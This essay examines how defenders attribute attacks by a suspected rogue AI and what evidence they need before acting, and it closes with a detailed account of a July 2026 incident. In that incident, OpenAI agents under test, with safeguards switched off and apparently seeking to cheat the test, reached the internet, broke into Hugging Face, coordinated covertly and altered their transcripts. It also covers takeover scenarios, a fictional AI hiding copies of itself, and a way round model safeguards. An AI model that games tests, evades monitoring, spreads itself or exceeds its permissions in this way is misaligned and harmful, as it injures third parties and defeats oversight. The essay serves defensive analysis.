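# Attribution and Evidentiary Thresholds Before Acting Against a Suspected Rogue AI

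## What a lawful defender must establish before acting

Attribution means finding out who or what is behind an activity. It remains difficult in computer security because attackers can route traffic through other people's computers, steal their passwords and plant misleading clues. An evidentiary threshold is the degree of certainty that a law, contract or internal policy requires before someone takes a given measure. For example, a court needs much more evidence to send a homeowner to prison than a police officer needs to search the house.

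A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues ends no responsible person authorised and that its developer or operator no longer effectively controls. Those who might act against it include its victims, companies that rent out computing power, the developer that trained it, police forces, courts and states. All of these defenders are bound by law, so before using their stronger measures they must show that something wrong is happening, and often who is responsible. A rogue AI that ignores the law can act without first proving anything to anyone.

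### The legal asymmetry

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025), a forum post written for the Existential Risk Observatory, considers AI systems capable enough to take over the world. Some are hostile or out of control. Others are "intent-aligned", meaning they do what the people in charge of them intend, and the hope is that these could stop the rest. The post argues that intent-alignment also constrains them. An intent-aligned AI acts for the people or company controlling it, who are liable for what it does, so in practice it has to stay within the law. Its opponent can spread to any server it breaks into, hire people with stolen money and manipulate others into helping, all without waiting for permission.

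The legal limits on a defensive AI depend on the kind of body it works for, and Otto and SammyDMartin distinguish five. A security company may defend its clients' systems against clear attackers but has few legal options beyond those systems. Police have wider powers, but only within their own state's territory and only after someone has broken a law, so they might never be able to act against an AI that gained power purely by manipulating people or entirely from abroad. An army typically can't act against its own state's citizens. It can act against foreign targets in ways that foreign law forbids, provided that it respects the law of war, but the other side may treat this as an act of war. A security service can work in secret, at home or abroad and potentially outside the local legal framework, but there is a similar risk of escalation if someone discovers the operation. The fifth kind,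 which is more speculative, is an AI "sovereign" that has taken over the functions of a state or closely advises its chief executive, and it may do whatever the constitution allows.

Whether a defender may act also depends on the AI's owner. If the owner agrees to have it stopped, as a developer that had lost control of its own model presumably would, the defender has permission. If the owner refuses, because they think the AI is harmless or want it to take over, perhaps only the police could intervene, and only if the AI was breaking the law. The analysis assumes that every AI has a human owner who is responsible for it. That assumption is harder to apply to a rogue AI running on stolen machines, because the defender has to find out whose AI it is before asking for the owner's consent.

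But Otto and SammyDMartin also note that a lawful defender may have money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, most of which an outlaw has to steal, fake or do without. When an AI breaks the law, its opponents also gain legal grounds to stop it. Legislators could give defensive AI wider permissions too, although Otto and SammyDMartin warn that looser rules might be dangerous in themselves and hard to pass.

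Neither side of this argument rests on measurement. Otto and SammyDMartin call the overall balance uncertain. Under their "single domain theorem", if an attacker can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, strength in other domains will not save the defender, but the theorem does not indicate how likely such a win is. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He expects well-behaved artificial general intelligences (AGIs) to fail against out-of-control ones in many scenarios. The obstacles he lists include people's lack of trust in their own AGIs and the reluctance of responsible actors to use them aggressively. A defender with full legal authority may still be reluctant to act, for instance because it might strike the wrong party.

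That worry is implicit in the list of five defenders, because each permission on the list depends on a finding of fact. The company must know that someone is attacking its client, the police must know that a crime has taken place within their territory, and the army must know that its target is foreign and hostile. Otto and SammyDMartin concentrate on what each body may do. They say much less about how it would establish these facts, which would remain a problem even under very permissive laws.

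### Three levels of attribution

Suppose robbers flee a bank in a car. A witness wrote down the number plate, so the police may find the car quickly. Finding out who was driving is harder, because the owner may have lent the car to someone or a thief may have taken it that morning. Finding the person who hired the driver is harder still, because that person may never have been near the bank.

Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) makes the same division for cyberattacks. Investigators can attribute an attack to a machine, to the person who launched it, or to the party ultimately responsible. Lin illustrates this with an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which an intruder in Greece has taken over. The intruder is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime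 group. The group's head is a close friend of a senior officer in Russia's security service, and the officer had complained to him over dinner about activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco.

Tracing the computers in this story is mostly technical work. Identifying the man takes other kinds of evidence, such as a question he posted about the target's security in a private forum that American intelligence had infiltrated. The last step is deciding whom to hold responsible. Even someone who knew every fact in the story could make a plausible case for blaming Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and Lin considers the choice among them a legal and political judgement. This is probably the most important point in his essay, because it means that better forensics cannot always settle who is responsible.

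An AI attacker complicates the three-level attribution scheme. The first level is still a server or an account on one. At the second level, investigators must determine whether a person was operating the system or a model was choosing its own targets and steps, a possibility that Lin mentions only in passing. The third level concerns legal responsibility, which might fall on the developer, the company that deployed the model or a thief who copied it. If the AI is truly rogue, nobody ordered the attack, but a court might still hold someone answerable for letting the AI loose.

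The level of attribution a defender needs depends on its aim. In Lin's account, stopping the damage requires finding the machine, prosecution requires identifying a person, and deterrence requires identifying the party that person acted for.

### How sure a defender has to be

Courts have a graded vocabulary for certainty. The main American standards run as follows, from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What it means | What it typically permits |
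|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing, more than a hunch | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | Facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that a crime has occurred, or that a search will turn up evidence of one | An arrest or a search warrant |
| Balance of probabilities (in American courts, "preponderance of the evidence") | More likely than not | Judgment in most civil cases |
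| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Graver civil measures, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | A criminal conviction |

Lin's own list has a sixth entry, substantial evidence, which American courts use mainly when they review the decisions of government agencies.

In the robbery, a car of the right make and colour speeding away from the bank would probably justify a stop, and a matching number plate would probably justify a search. To convict the driver, prosecutors would have to rule out any reasonable possibility that someone else had the car that day. The police might have overwhelming proof that the car was used in the robbery but only a vague suspicion about who paid for it to be carried out. A threshold therefore always applies to a particular claim at a particular level of attribution. A judge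 can issue a warrant to search a computer on probable cause even if nobody yet knows who was using it.

Intelligence agencies instead grade their judgements by level of confidence. Under the guidelines that Lin quotes, high confidence generally means that a judgement rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the question allows a solid answer, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or sufficiently corroborated to justify higher confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that analysts have serious concerns about their sources. Private investigators have adopted the same scale, and the security company Sophos defines moderate confidence in almost the same words.

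These levels describe how good the basis for a judgement is, which is supposed to be separate from how likely the judgement is to be true. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive for American analysts from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" as 80 to 95, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. So an analyst might write that an uncontrolled AI is likely to be behind an intrusion, and then add in a separate sentence that she has low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one set of server logs.

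In practice, agencies apply confidence levels inconsistently. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper completed around 2019 and later released by ODNI, found that the original 2007 directive had never defined the levels. Most agencies adopted the same three terms but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put source quality first, but some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The 2015 revision did not end the confusion, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most products. The paper also questions whether likelihood and confidence can be separated as neatly as the rules imply. For example, it treats as nonsensical a low-confidence judgment that one country will almost certainly invade another. A defender who receives two reports marked "moderate confidence" from different agencies should not assume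 that the evidence behind them is equally good.

No one can convert a confidence level into a legal standard either. After the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, critics objected that the published evidence was too weak for a court. Lin answers that legal standards of proof do not govern national security decisions. Officials ask whether a decision is reasonable given everything they know, including secret and improperly gathered information that a trial judge might exclude. They usually want more confidence before a destructive response than before a diplomatic protest. This seems right as a description of how governments decide, but it is less helpful to a defender who needs other people to act. Lin expects public scepticism to force officials to reveal more of their evidence, and a judge or a cloud company deciding whether to disconnect a suspected AI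 may be no more willing than the public to take an agency's word.

### Detection, attribution and authorisation

Discussions of slow responses often conflate three delays. Detection delay is the time from the start of an activity until someone notices that it is wrong. Attribution delay is the time from then until the defender has identified the source well enough to act. Authorisation delay is the time it takes to get permission from whoever can grant it.

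Detection can be slow because an AI's misconduct may look like ordinary work. In a fictional scenario by Otto and SammyDMartin, a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 hides copies of itself in other systems and passes this off as fault tolerance. Routine checks miss it, but monitoring tools eventually pick up unusual encrypted traffic and unexplained demand for computing power. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) grades such warning signs on a scale that reaches five. Isolated incidents in deployed systems count as level two, and measurable harm is one of the signs of level four. A defender who waited for level four before investigating would have used much of the available time on detection alone.

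The difficulty with attribution is mainly speed. Combining evidence from many sources can take weeks or months, so early judgements are generally less reliable than late ones. Lin concludes that it is hard to attribute an attack both promptly and with high confidence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how this delay affected participants in four exercises at RAND, a research organisation. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and learned only in the second round, set a week later, that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Until then, they favoured incompatible responses depending on who was responsible. If China had done it, they wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait, and if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's urgent help in locking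 down networks. The designers chose the one-week interval, so it is not an estimate of how long a real investigation would take.

Investigators may need legal authorisation to gather evidence as well as to act on it. In Lin's San Francisco example, they need a subpoena to learn from the internet provider which customer's connection in Arkansas carried the attack, and a search warrant to examine the computer. Slow authorisation can delay attribution, and because the provider may keep the relevant logs only briefly, it can also leave investigators with no trail to follow.

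The delays nevertheless have different remedies. Better monitoring shortens detection, and permissions agreed in advance shorten authorisation, but neither reveals whose AI is on the network. In the LogiCore-7 story, attribution causes no delay because the defenders are dealing with a known product on known servers and the organisations involved cooperate, so they can isolate it almost as soon as they notice it. Without those conditions, the defenders would still have to work out what they were facing and who was responsible for it. Attribution took eleven days in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an AI that is gaining computing power can keep growing during that time.

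## Which defences need a known culprit

Many ordinary defences change only the defender's own systems, so they work the same way whoever the intruder is, and a defender can use them while an investigation is still under way. Measures that interfere with other people's property require more knowledge, and measures that punish someone require the most.

The table lists the main measures in roughly that order. A workload is one or more programs running on rented computers. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Countermeasures are acts short of force that would normally break international law but a state may take against another state that has wronged it.

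| Measure | What the defender must know | Cost of a mistaken identification | Can the defender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw | That the flaw exists | Very little, though a bad patch can break systems | Usually, by removing the patch |
| Replacing credentials | That someone may have stolen them | Staff and programs lose access for a while | Yes |
| Isolating machines | Which machines show signs of intrusion | Healthy machines stop working for their users | Yes, apart from the lost time |
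| Blocking traffic | Which addresses the harmful traffic comes from | Innocent users of those addresses lose access | Yes |
| Suspending a workload | Which account is running it | An innocent customer's service goes down | Mostly, if the provider keeps the data |
| Seizing a server | Where it is, with a court's permission | Innocent customers lose service and may lose private data | Only partly |
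| Shutting down a model | Which model it is and who can switch it off | Legitimate users lose the model while the real attacker keeps running | Yes, by restarting it |
| Securing a model's weights | Which model it is and who developed it | The wrong developer locks down while the right one stays exposed | Yes, but not any theft in the meantime |
| Arrest | Which person is responsible | An innocent person loses their liberty and perhaps their job | Only partly |
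| Sanctions | Which person, company or state is responsible | Innocent people lose money, and relations between states suffer | Only partly |
| Countermeasures | Which state is legally responsible | The defender itself breaks international law | Only partly |
| Force | Who is responsible and which targets are lawful | Deaths, and possibly a war | No |

The last two columns are judgements based on how each measure works. There seems to be no good data on the harm caused by mistaken suspensions, seizures or arrests in cases like these.

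### Defences that need only signs of intrusion

Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), an organisation declares an incident when events meet criteria it has already defined. It may apply those criteria to what it assumes about the activity as well as what it knows. It need only try to identify the attackers, and it does this later, during the analysis.

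Lin's San Francisco example shows why it is reasonable to block an attack before identifying the culprit. An administrator who sees a computer in Arkansas deleting his files can cut it off immediately, whether or not its 84-year-old owner is to blame. If she is innocent, she loses only a connection she didn't know about. The block may only help temporarily, though, because the attacker may have other machines.

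A defence that doesn't need a known culprit can still do harm. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, recalls the faulty software update from a cybersecurity company that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024. That disruption happened without anyone misidentifying an attacker. A hospital that isolates its own machines on a false alarm could also harm patients, even though it can reconnect the machines an hour later.

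Quick containment can also make attribution harder. NIST tells organisations to weigh fast recovery against observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. Once defenders disconnect an infected machine, they can no longer watch where the intruder goes next, and they may need that information to justify stronger measures later. Against an AI that can copy itself, containment should probably come first, because each new copy adds to the work, but defenders should save the logs and disk contents before they wipe anything.

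### Knowing the model may not be enough

The measures in the middle rows of the table require a defender to identify an account, a server or a model. Suspension by a cloud provider is usually the quickest, because the provider controls the hardware, while seizure generally has to wait for a court. Shutting down the model works only if the developer controls every running copy.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates extra credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach, and it feeds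 the firm false logs. Tracing the model to its developer would help investigators less than they hoped, because the licence gives the developer no operational control over this version or the hardware running it.

Defenders would then need to find the hardware. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the places where a rogue AI might run are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have trained it. Their white paper ranks six responses, from monitoring up to cutting grid power, which they consider the least precise and most costly. Cutting grid power may not work even if defenders have found the right building. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

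Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise the same difficulty. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, gave senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France a fictional crisis in which criminals were using a government-backed model for cyberattacks. At first, the officials could put pressure on the model's developer. They lost that leverage in the second half, when an open-weight competitor with equal abilities and few safeguards appeared, even though they knew the model's name in both halves.

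Arrest, sanctions, countermeasures and force all require a responsible party, and how much evidence governments want depends on who the suspect is. Lin expects policymakers to ask for more confidence before acting against a powerful state, or one with which they have many important ties, than against a weak or isolated one. The same server logs might therefore justify sanctions against a small, isolated country but not against China.

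### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which begins with the fatal cyberattack in Los Angeles, faced this choice among suspects. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with groups of 11 to 14 people. Participants included current and former officials, among them former deputy secretaries, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and asked each group to recommend a course of action to the president.

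In the first of two turns, the players knew that someone had attacked autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and that other countries were reporting similar attacks. In the second turn, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. By then, the agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

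The players' preferred responses to different culprits conflicted mainly over how to treat China. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that called for rapid mobilisation. But they wanted a broad international coalition, including China, against terrorists, and China's urgent help against a rogue AI.

The United States could hardly send forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for deep cooperation on network security. If the attacker was an AI, mobilising against China might destroy the partnership that the players needed to fight it. If the attacker was China, joint work on network defence could presumably give Beijing useful information about American weaknesses. Still, a government could pursue some deterrence and some cooperation at the same time, and the players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

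The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive action. So a government may feel strong pressure to go beyond these options before it knows who attacked it.

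For attribution, the players most wanted a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly. They wanted to find an AI agent's origin or owner, and to tell whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. They were unsure who would do this work, since most of the expertise is in private AI companies and the government would depend on network owners for data.

Most of their other requests had little to do with naming a culprit:

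- the ability to shut down particular robots, vehicles and infrastructure, in cooperation with the companies that make and run them, instead of shutting down everything
- backups for critical systems, and communications that a rogue AI could not compromise
- a back channel to China, opened before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI
- rules of engagement for such an opponent, and some means of counterattack, with suggestions running from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons

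Many players thought an AI that had spread as far as the one in the second turn might be nearly impossible to fight effectively. By then they knew the culprit and could choose the right plan for it, but perhaps no plan would have worked.

The exercise is decent evidence about what experienced people want when they don't know who attacked them, but much weaker evidence about what would work. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation, and Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. There were also only four runs, while a later report in the same series, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), draws on 26 games about economic disruption.

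A more basic problem is that the designers built the uncertainty into the scenario. They withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and made how to respond to that uncertainty one of the players' decisions, so it is not very surprising that attribution came up in every run. They then removed the uncertainty completely in the second turn. A real government would more likely get a contested judgement that improved slowly, and the exercise did not test how players would act on one. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might give players a rapid attribution capability, which would better test how much it helps.

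In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects to a related habit in cybersecurity debates, where news media treat a disaster scenario as evidence that the disaster is likely. He is writing about AI companies' internal exercises, but his warning also applies to the four runs, which don't show how likely a robot insurgency is.

Shamir and colleagues report that officials in the European exercises spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, because they had no agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Better attribution alone would not have settled that debate, since the officials already knew that criminals were using a particular model.

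### Extreme measures against an AI that is everywhere

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a rogue AI that had spread around the world or was about to. Its three options are a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, and specialised AI that fights the rogue one. None requires knowing who built or released the rogue AI.

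One way to attempt an internet shutdown is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes they announce to other networks, but many of those companies are outside the United States. Another is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This may be more practical, because nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have headquarters in the United States. However, stored copies of the address records would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

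An electromagnetic pulse attack would detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground to damage electronics below. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States might take 50 to 100 of them, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land might take about 150. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse by an amount that is hard to predict, and data centres may be among the better-shielded ones. The attack would also wreck power grids that people need to survive and fight back. It would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

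Specialised AI would do less damage if it worked. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. A hunter/killer could use whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could steal. But to win, the hunter/killer might need so much independence that people could not keep control of it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, although they are highly speculative.

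All three options require great confidence that the threat is real. Vermeer does not set a standard of proof. He assumes that someone has already determined that the AI poses a "likely, imminent, and catastrophic" risk. American intelligence analysts can use "likely" for a probability as low as 55 per cent, and it would be reckless to set off nuclear weapons over other countries at those odds. Near certainty seems a more sensible requirement for an irreversible measure that could kill many people, although the case for it weakens if waiting is also likely to be catastrophic.

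Vermeer argues that a pulse attack is viable only if other nuclear powers are unlikely to respond with their own weapons, which would require credible communication about the attack's purpose. The defender would also have to convince those powers that the target was a rogue AI, perhaps within hours and on American evidence.

Finding the AI's machines could make such a gamble unnecessary. Vermeer thinks a defender who can identify specific targets would probably do better with less destructive options, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region. A government is most likely to consider a global measure when it is sure the AI is dangerous but cannot work out where it is running.

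## The Hugging Face intrusion: eleven days to identify an AI attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long series of steps by itself. OpenAI was running these agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were apparently looking for a way to cheat on the test, and OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI didn't know either for another week.

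### From intrusion to identification

Most of the dates come from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before anyone had identified the source of the intrusion, and OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August.

| July 2026 | What happened | What the companies knew about the source |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Agents take over an outside machine as a base and find Hugging Face passwords online | Nothing |
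| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face cuts them off on the 13th | Hugging Face knows that it has an intruder |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, having reported it to law enforcement | An autonomous AI system, model unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected | OpenAI does not connect the attack with its tests |
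| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems | OpenAI knows that its agents are misbehaving, but not that they attacked Hugging Face |
| 20 | The companies compare evidence | They conclude that they are probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly names its models as the source | The public knows too |
| 20–29 | OpenAI blocks the test, then shuts down the main model and its relatives | The developer and models are known |

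The eleven days run from 9 July, the date of the first action that Hugging Face could reconstruct, to 20 July. The attribution delay itself starts at detection, and that date is less clear. Hugging Face's disclosure, published on a Thursday, places detection "earlier this week", probably on Monday 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on 11 July. The delay was therefore seven days by Hugging Face's account and nine by the Journal's.

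Press accounts also differ from the companies' accounts on when the two first spoke. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters report that dates first contact to 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists OpenAI's inquiry under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI's report gives 17 July. That date is probably right, since OpenAI has the correspondence and little reason to invent an inquiry that makes it look oblivious. Reuters' sources may have been thinking of the first conversation about the agents.

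By 16 July, Hugging Face knew a good deal about how its attacker behaved from logs of more than 17,000 actions. Its staff first tried to analyse the logs with commercial language models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model they could run themselves, and did the analysis in hours instead of days. The logs pointed to an autonomous system that seemed to be built on a security research tool.

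Hugging Face couldn't tell from the logs which model the agent was using. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions, and both guesses were wrong. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the company had suspected a frontier lab (a developer of the most advanced models) because the agent was so sophisticated. That suspicion was correct but not specific to any one lab.

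### The evidence that linked the two investigations

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, a server from which agents under test could fetch software packages. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours later. They had no reason yet to suspect a link to Hugging Face, because the alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. According to OpenAI, that attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The discovery was therefore partly luck, since this alert would not have gone off if the agents had left OpenAI's internal systems alone.

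The agents had been keeping stolen material and attack files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". On 20 July, responders searching files preserved from that account found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigators had found that an attacker had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

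None of these clues would have been enough alone. Stolen credentials can pass between thieves. A hostname might mean that the attacker had passed through OpenAI's systems, or wanted investigators to think so. The password for the storage account had leaked onto the public internet, so anyone could have used it. But all three appearing in two unrelated investigations would be a remarkable coincidence.

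Even together, the clues show only that the same intruder was active at both companies. A criminal gang that broke into OpenAI and then Hugging Face could have left all of them. To rule that out, investigators needed OpenAI's records of its test runs, which show the agents' reasoning and actions.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined some of those records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had access to more than a thousand transcripts and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board inside Artifactory and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Although agents had altered small parts of some transcripts, these findings are good evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. The review did not cover OpenAI's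 own investigation, so the only account of how the companies made the match comes from OpenAI.

### What each company could do before and after the match

Hugging Face did nearly all of its defensive work while the attacker was anonymous. It closed the flaws, removed the intruder from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

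The attack was already fading by the time Hugging Face cut the agents' network access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT consultancy, gives 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Wijk and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the tests, because many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. A rogue AI running on stolen machines would not stop when a test run ended, so the case is weaker evidence that containment works than it first appears.

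Containment at Hugging Face also did not stop agents elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Between that day's alert and the first shutdowns hours later, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems.

OpenAI could begin stopping the test runs on 19 July because it knew they were its own and were misbehaving. The match on 20 July led to much broader action. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely, cut off internet access for research workloads and removed Artifactory from that environment. By 23 July it had reported every workload in the main research model's family shut down and had locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Although OpenAI owned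 the model and the hardware, it did not find the last running copy until 29 July, nine days after the match. It then shut down that copy, a saved version that was still receiving a little traffic.

The shutdown OpenAI describes covers only the research model and models related to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was a commercial product, and OpenAI stresses that the public version runs with safeguards the tested version lacked. Shutting down every model involved would have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the attack.

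Identification also helped other victims. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and promised to notify the services' owners. Hugging Face had found signs of some of this activity, but only OpenAI could search the agents' records for the rest. OpenAI also helped with Hugging Face's post-mortem and gave the company access, for defensive work, to models that ordinary customers cannot get.

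### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents well before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

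Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an Artifactory outage. When responders investigated an alert the next day, they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

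OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its significance, when they dealt with the July outage. The company's responders had found agents passing messages through Artifactory on 27 June, but this information apparently did not reach the leaders who needed it.

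These failures happened because the responders didn't think the activity was serious enough to stop, not because they couldn't attribute it. On 27 June they knew which test was causing the trouble, and their own employer was running it. They needed no court order or outside permission to stop it. Better forensic tools would not have changed their view of how serious it was.

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so a port sweep would not have looked as alarming as it would on an ordinary office network. The evidence on 5 July was stronger, because administrator control of a shared server went far beyond the test. OpenAI now plans to specify in advance which behaviours require escalation and who may pause a run. These rules could help with the next ambiguous alert if someone is willing to stop an expensive experiment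 over a possible false alarm.

### What would fail without a cooperative developer

Hugging Face could have contained the attack, and probably reconstructed much of it, regardless of who was behind it. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The timeline draws partly on logs that the agents had left on the outside machine they used as a base, which Hugging Face retrieved while stopping the intrusion. Hugging Face was fortunate to have these logs, since a more careful attacker might have deleted them.

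Proving that OpenAI was the source would have been much harder. If Hugging Face had found the hostname and storage account but OpenAI had refused to talk, the hostname would have given investigators a good reason to examine OpenAI, but not proof. Police would probably have needed legal orders to obtain records from OpenAI and from the company hosting the storage account. Fox Business reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. The FBI has declined to comment, so it is unclear whether its agents were close to identifying the source.

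Investigators outside OpenAI might have been unable to identify the model. Only a few OpenAI employees had used the main research model, so outsiders had no samples of its behaviour to compare with the attack. They also could not have shut it down. If a thief had copied the weights, or an AI had moved itself to rented servers under a false name, there might have been no developer with useful logs and no one with control of every copy. Investigators might then have traced the attack only to a server or an account, which is the first level of attribution.

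OpenAI cooperated, but it was slow to suspect its own agents. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it had read about an autonomous attacker apparently built on a security-research tool. It had been running autonomous agents on a security test that month, and less than two weeks earlier had caught some of them taking over an internal server. Yet it asked Hugging Face about the safety of its own data. After the alert on 19 July prompted staff to examine OpenAI's agents, they linked them to the attack in about a day.

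For most of the delay, then, OpenAI had the information needed to identify the attacker but wasn't looking for it. If Hugging Face already had the hostname and storage account on 16 July, sending them to the major AI developers might have saved several days. That would not work against an AI whose developer was hostile or had lost track of it. Identifying such an AI seems likely to take longer than eleven days, even though a more alert OpenAI could easily have identified this one sooner.

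The week of uncertainty could also have been more dangerous. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Between 13 and 20 July, nothing Hugging Face had published ruled out such a model as the attacker.

### The legal aftermath

OpenAI's admission settled who had built and run the agents, but not who was legally responsible for the break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported on 21 July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Prosecutors can still bring a case when the victim is forgiving, though they may be less likely to.

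In early August, Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread out of control after Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it in 1988. A jury convicted Morris. An appeals court upheld the verdict, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them.

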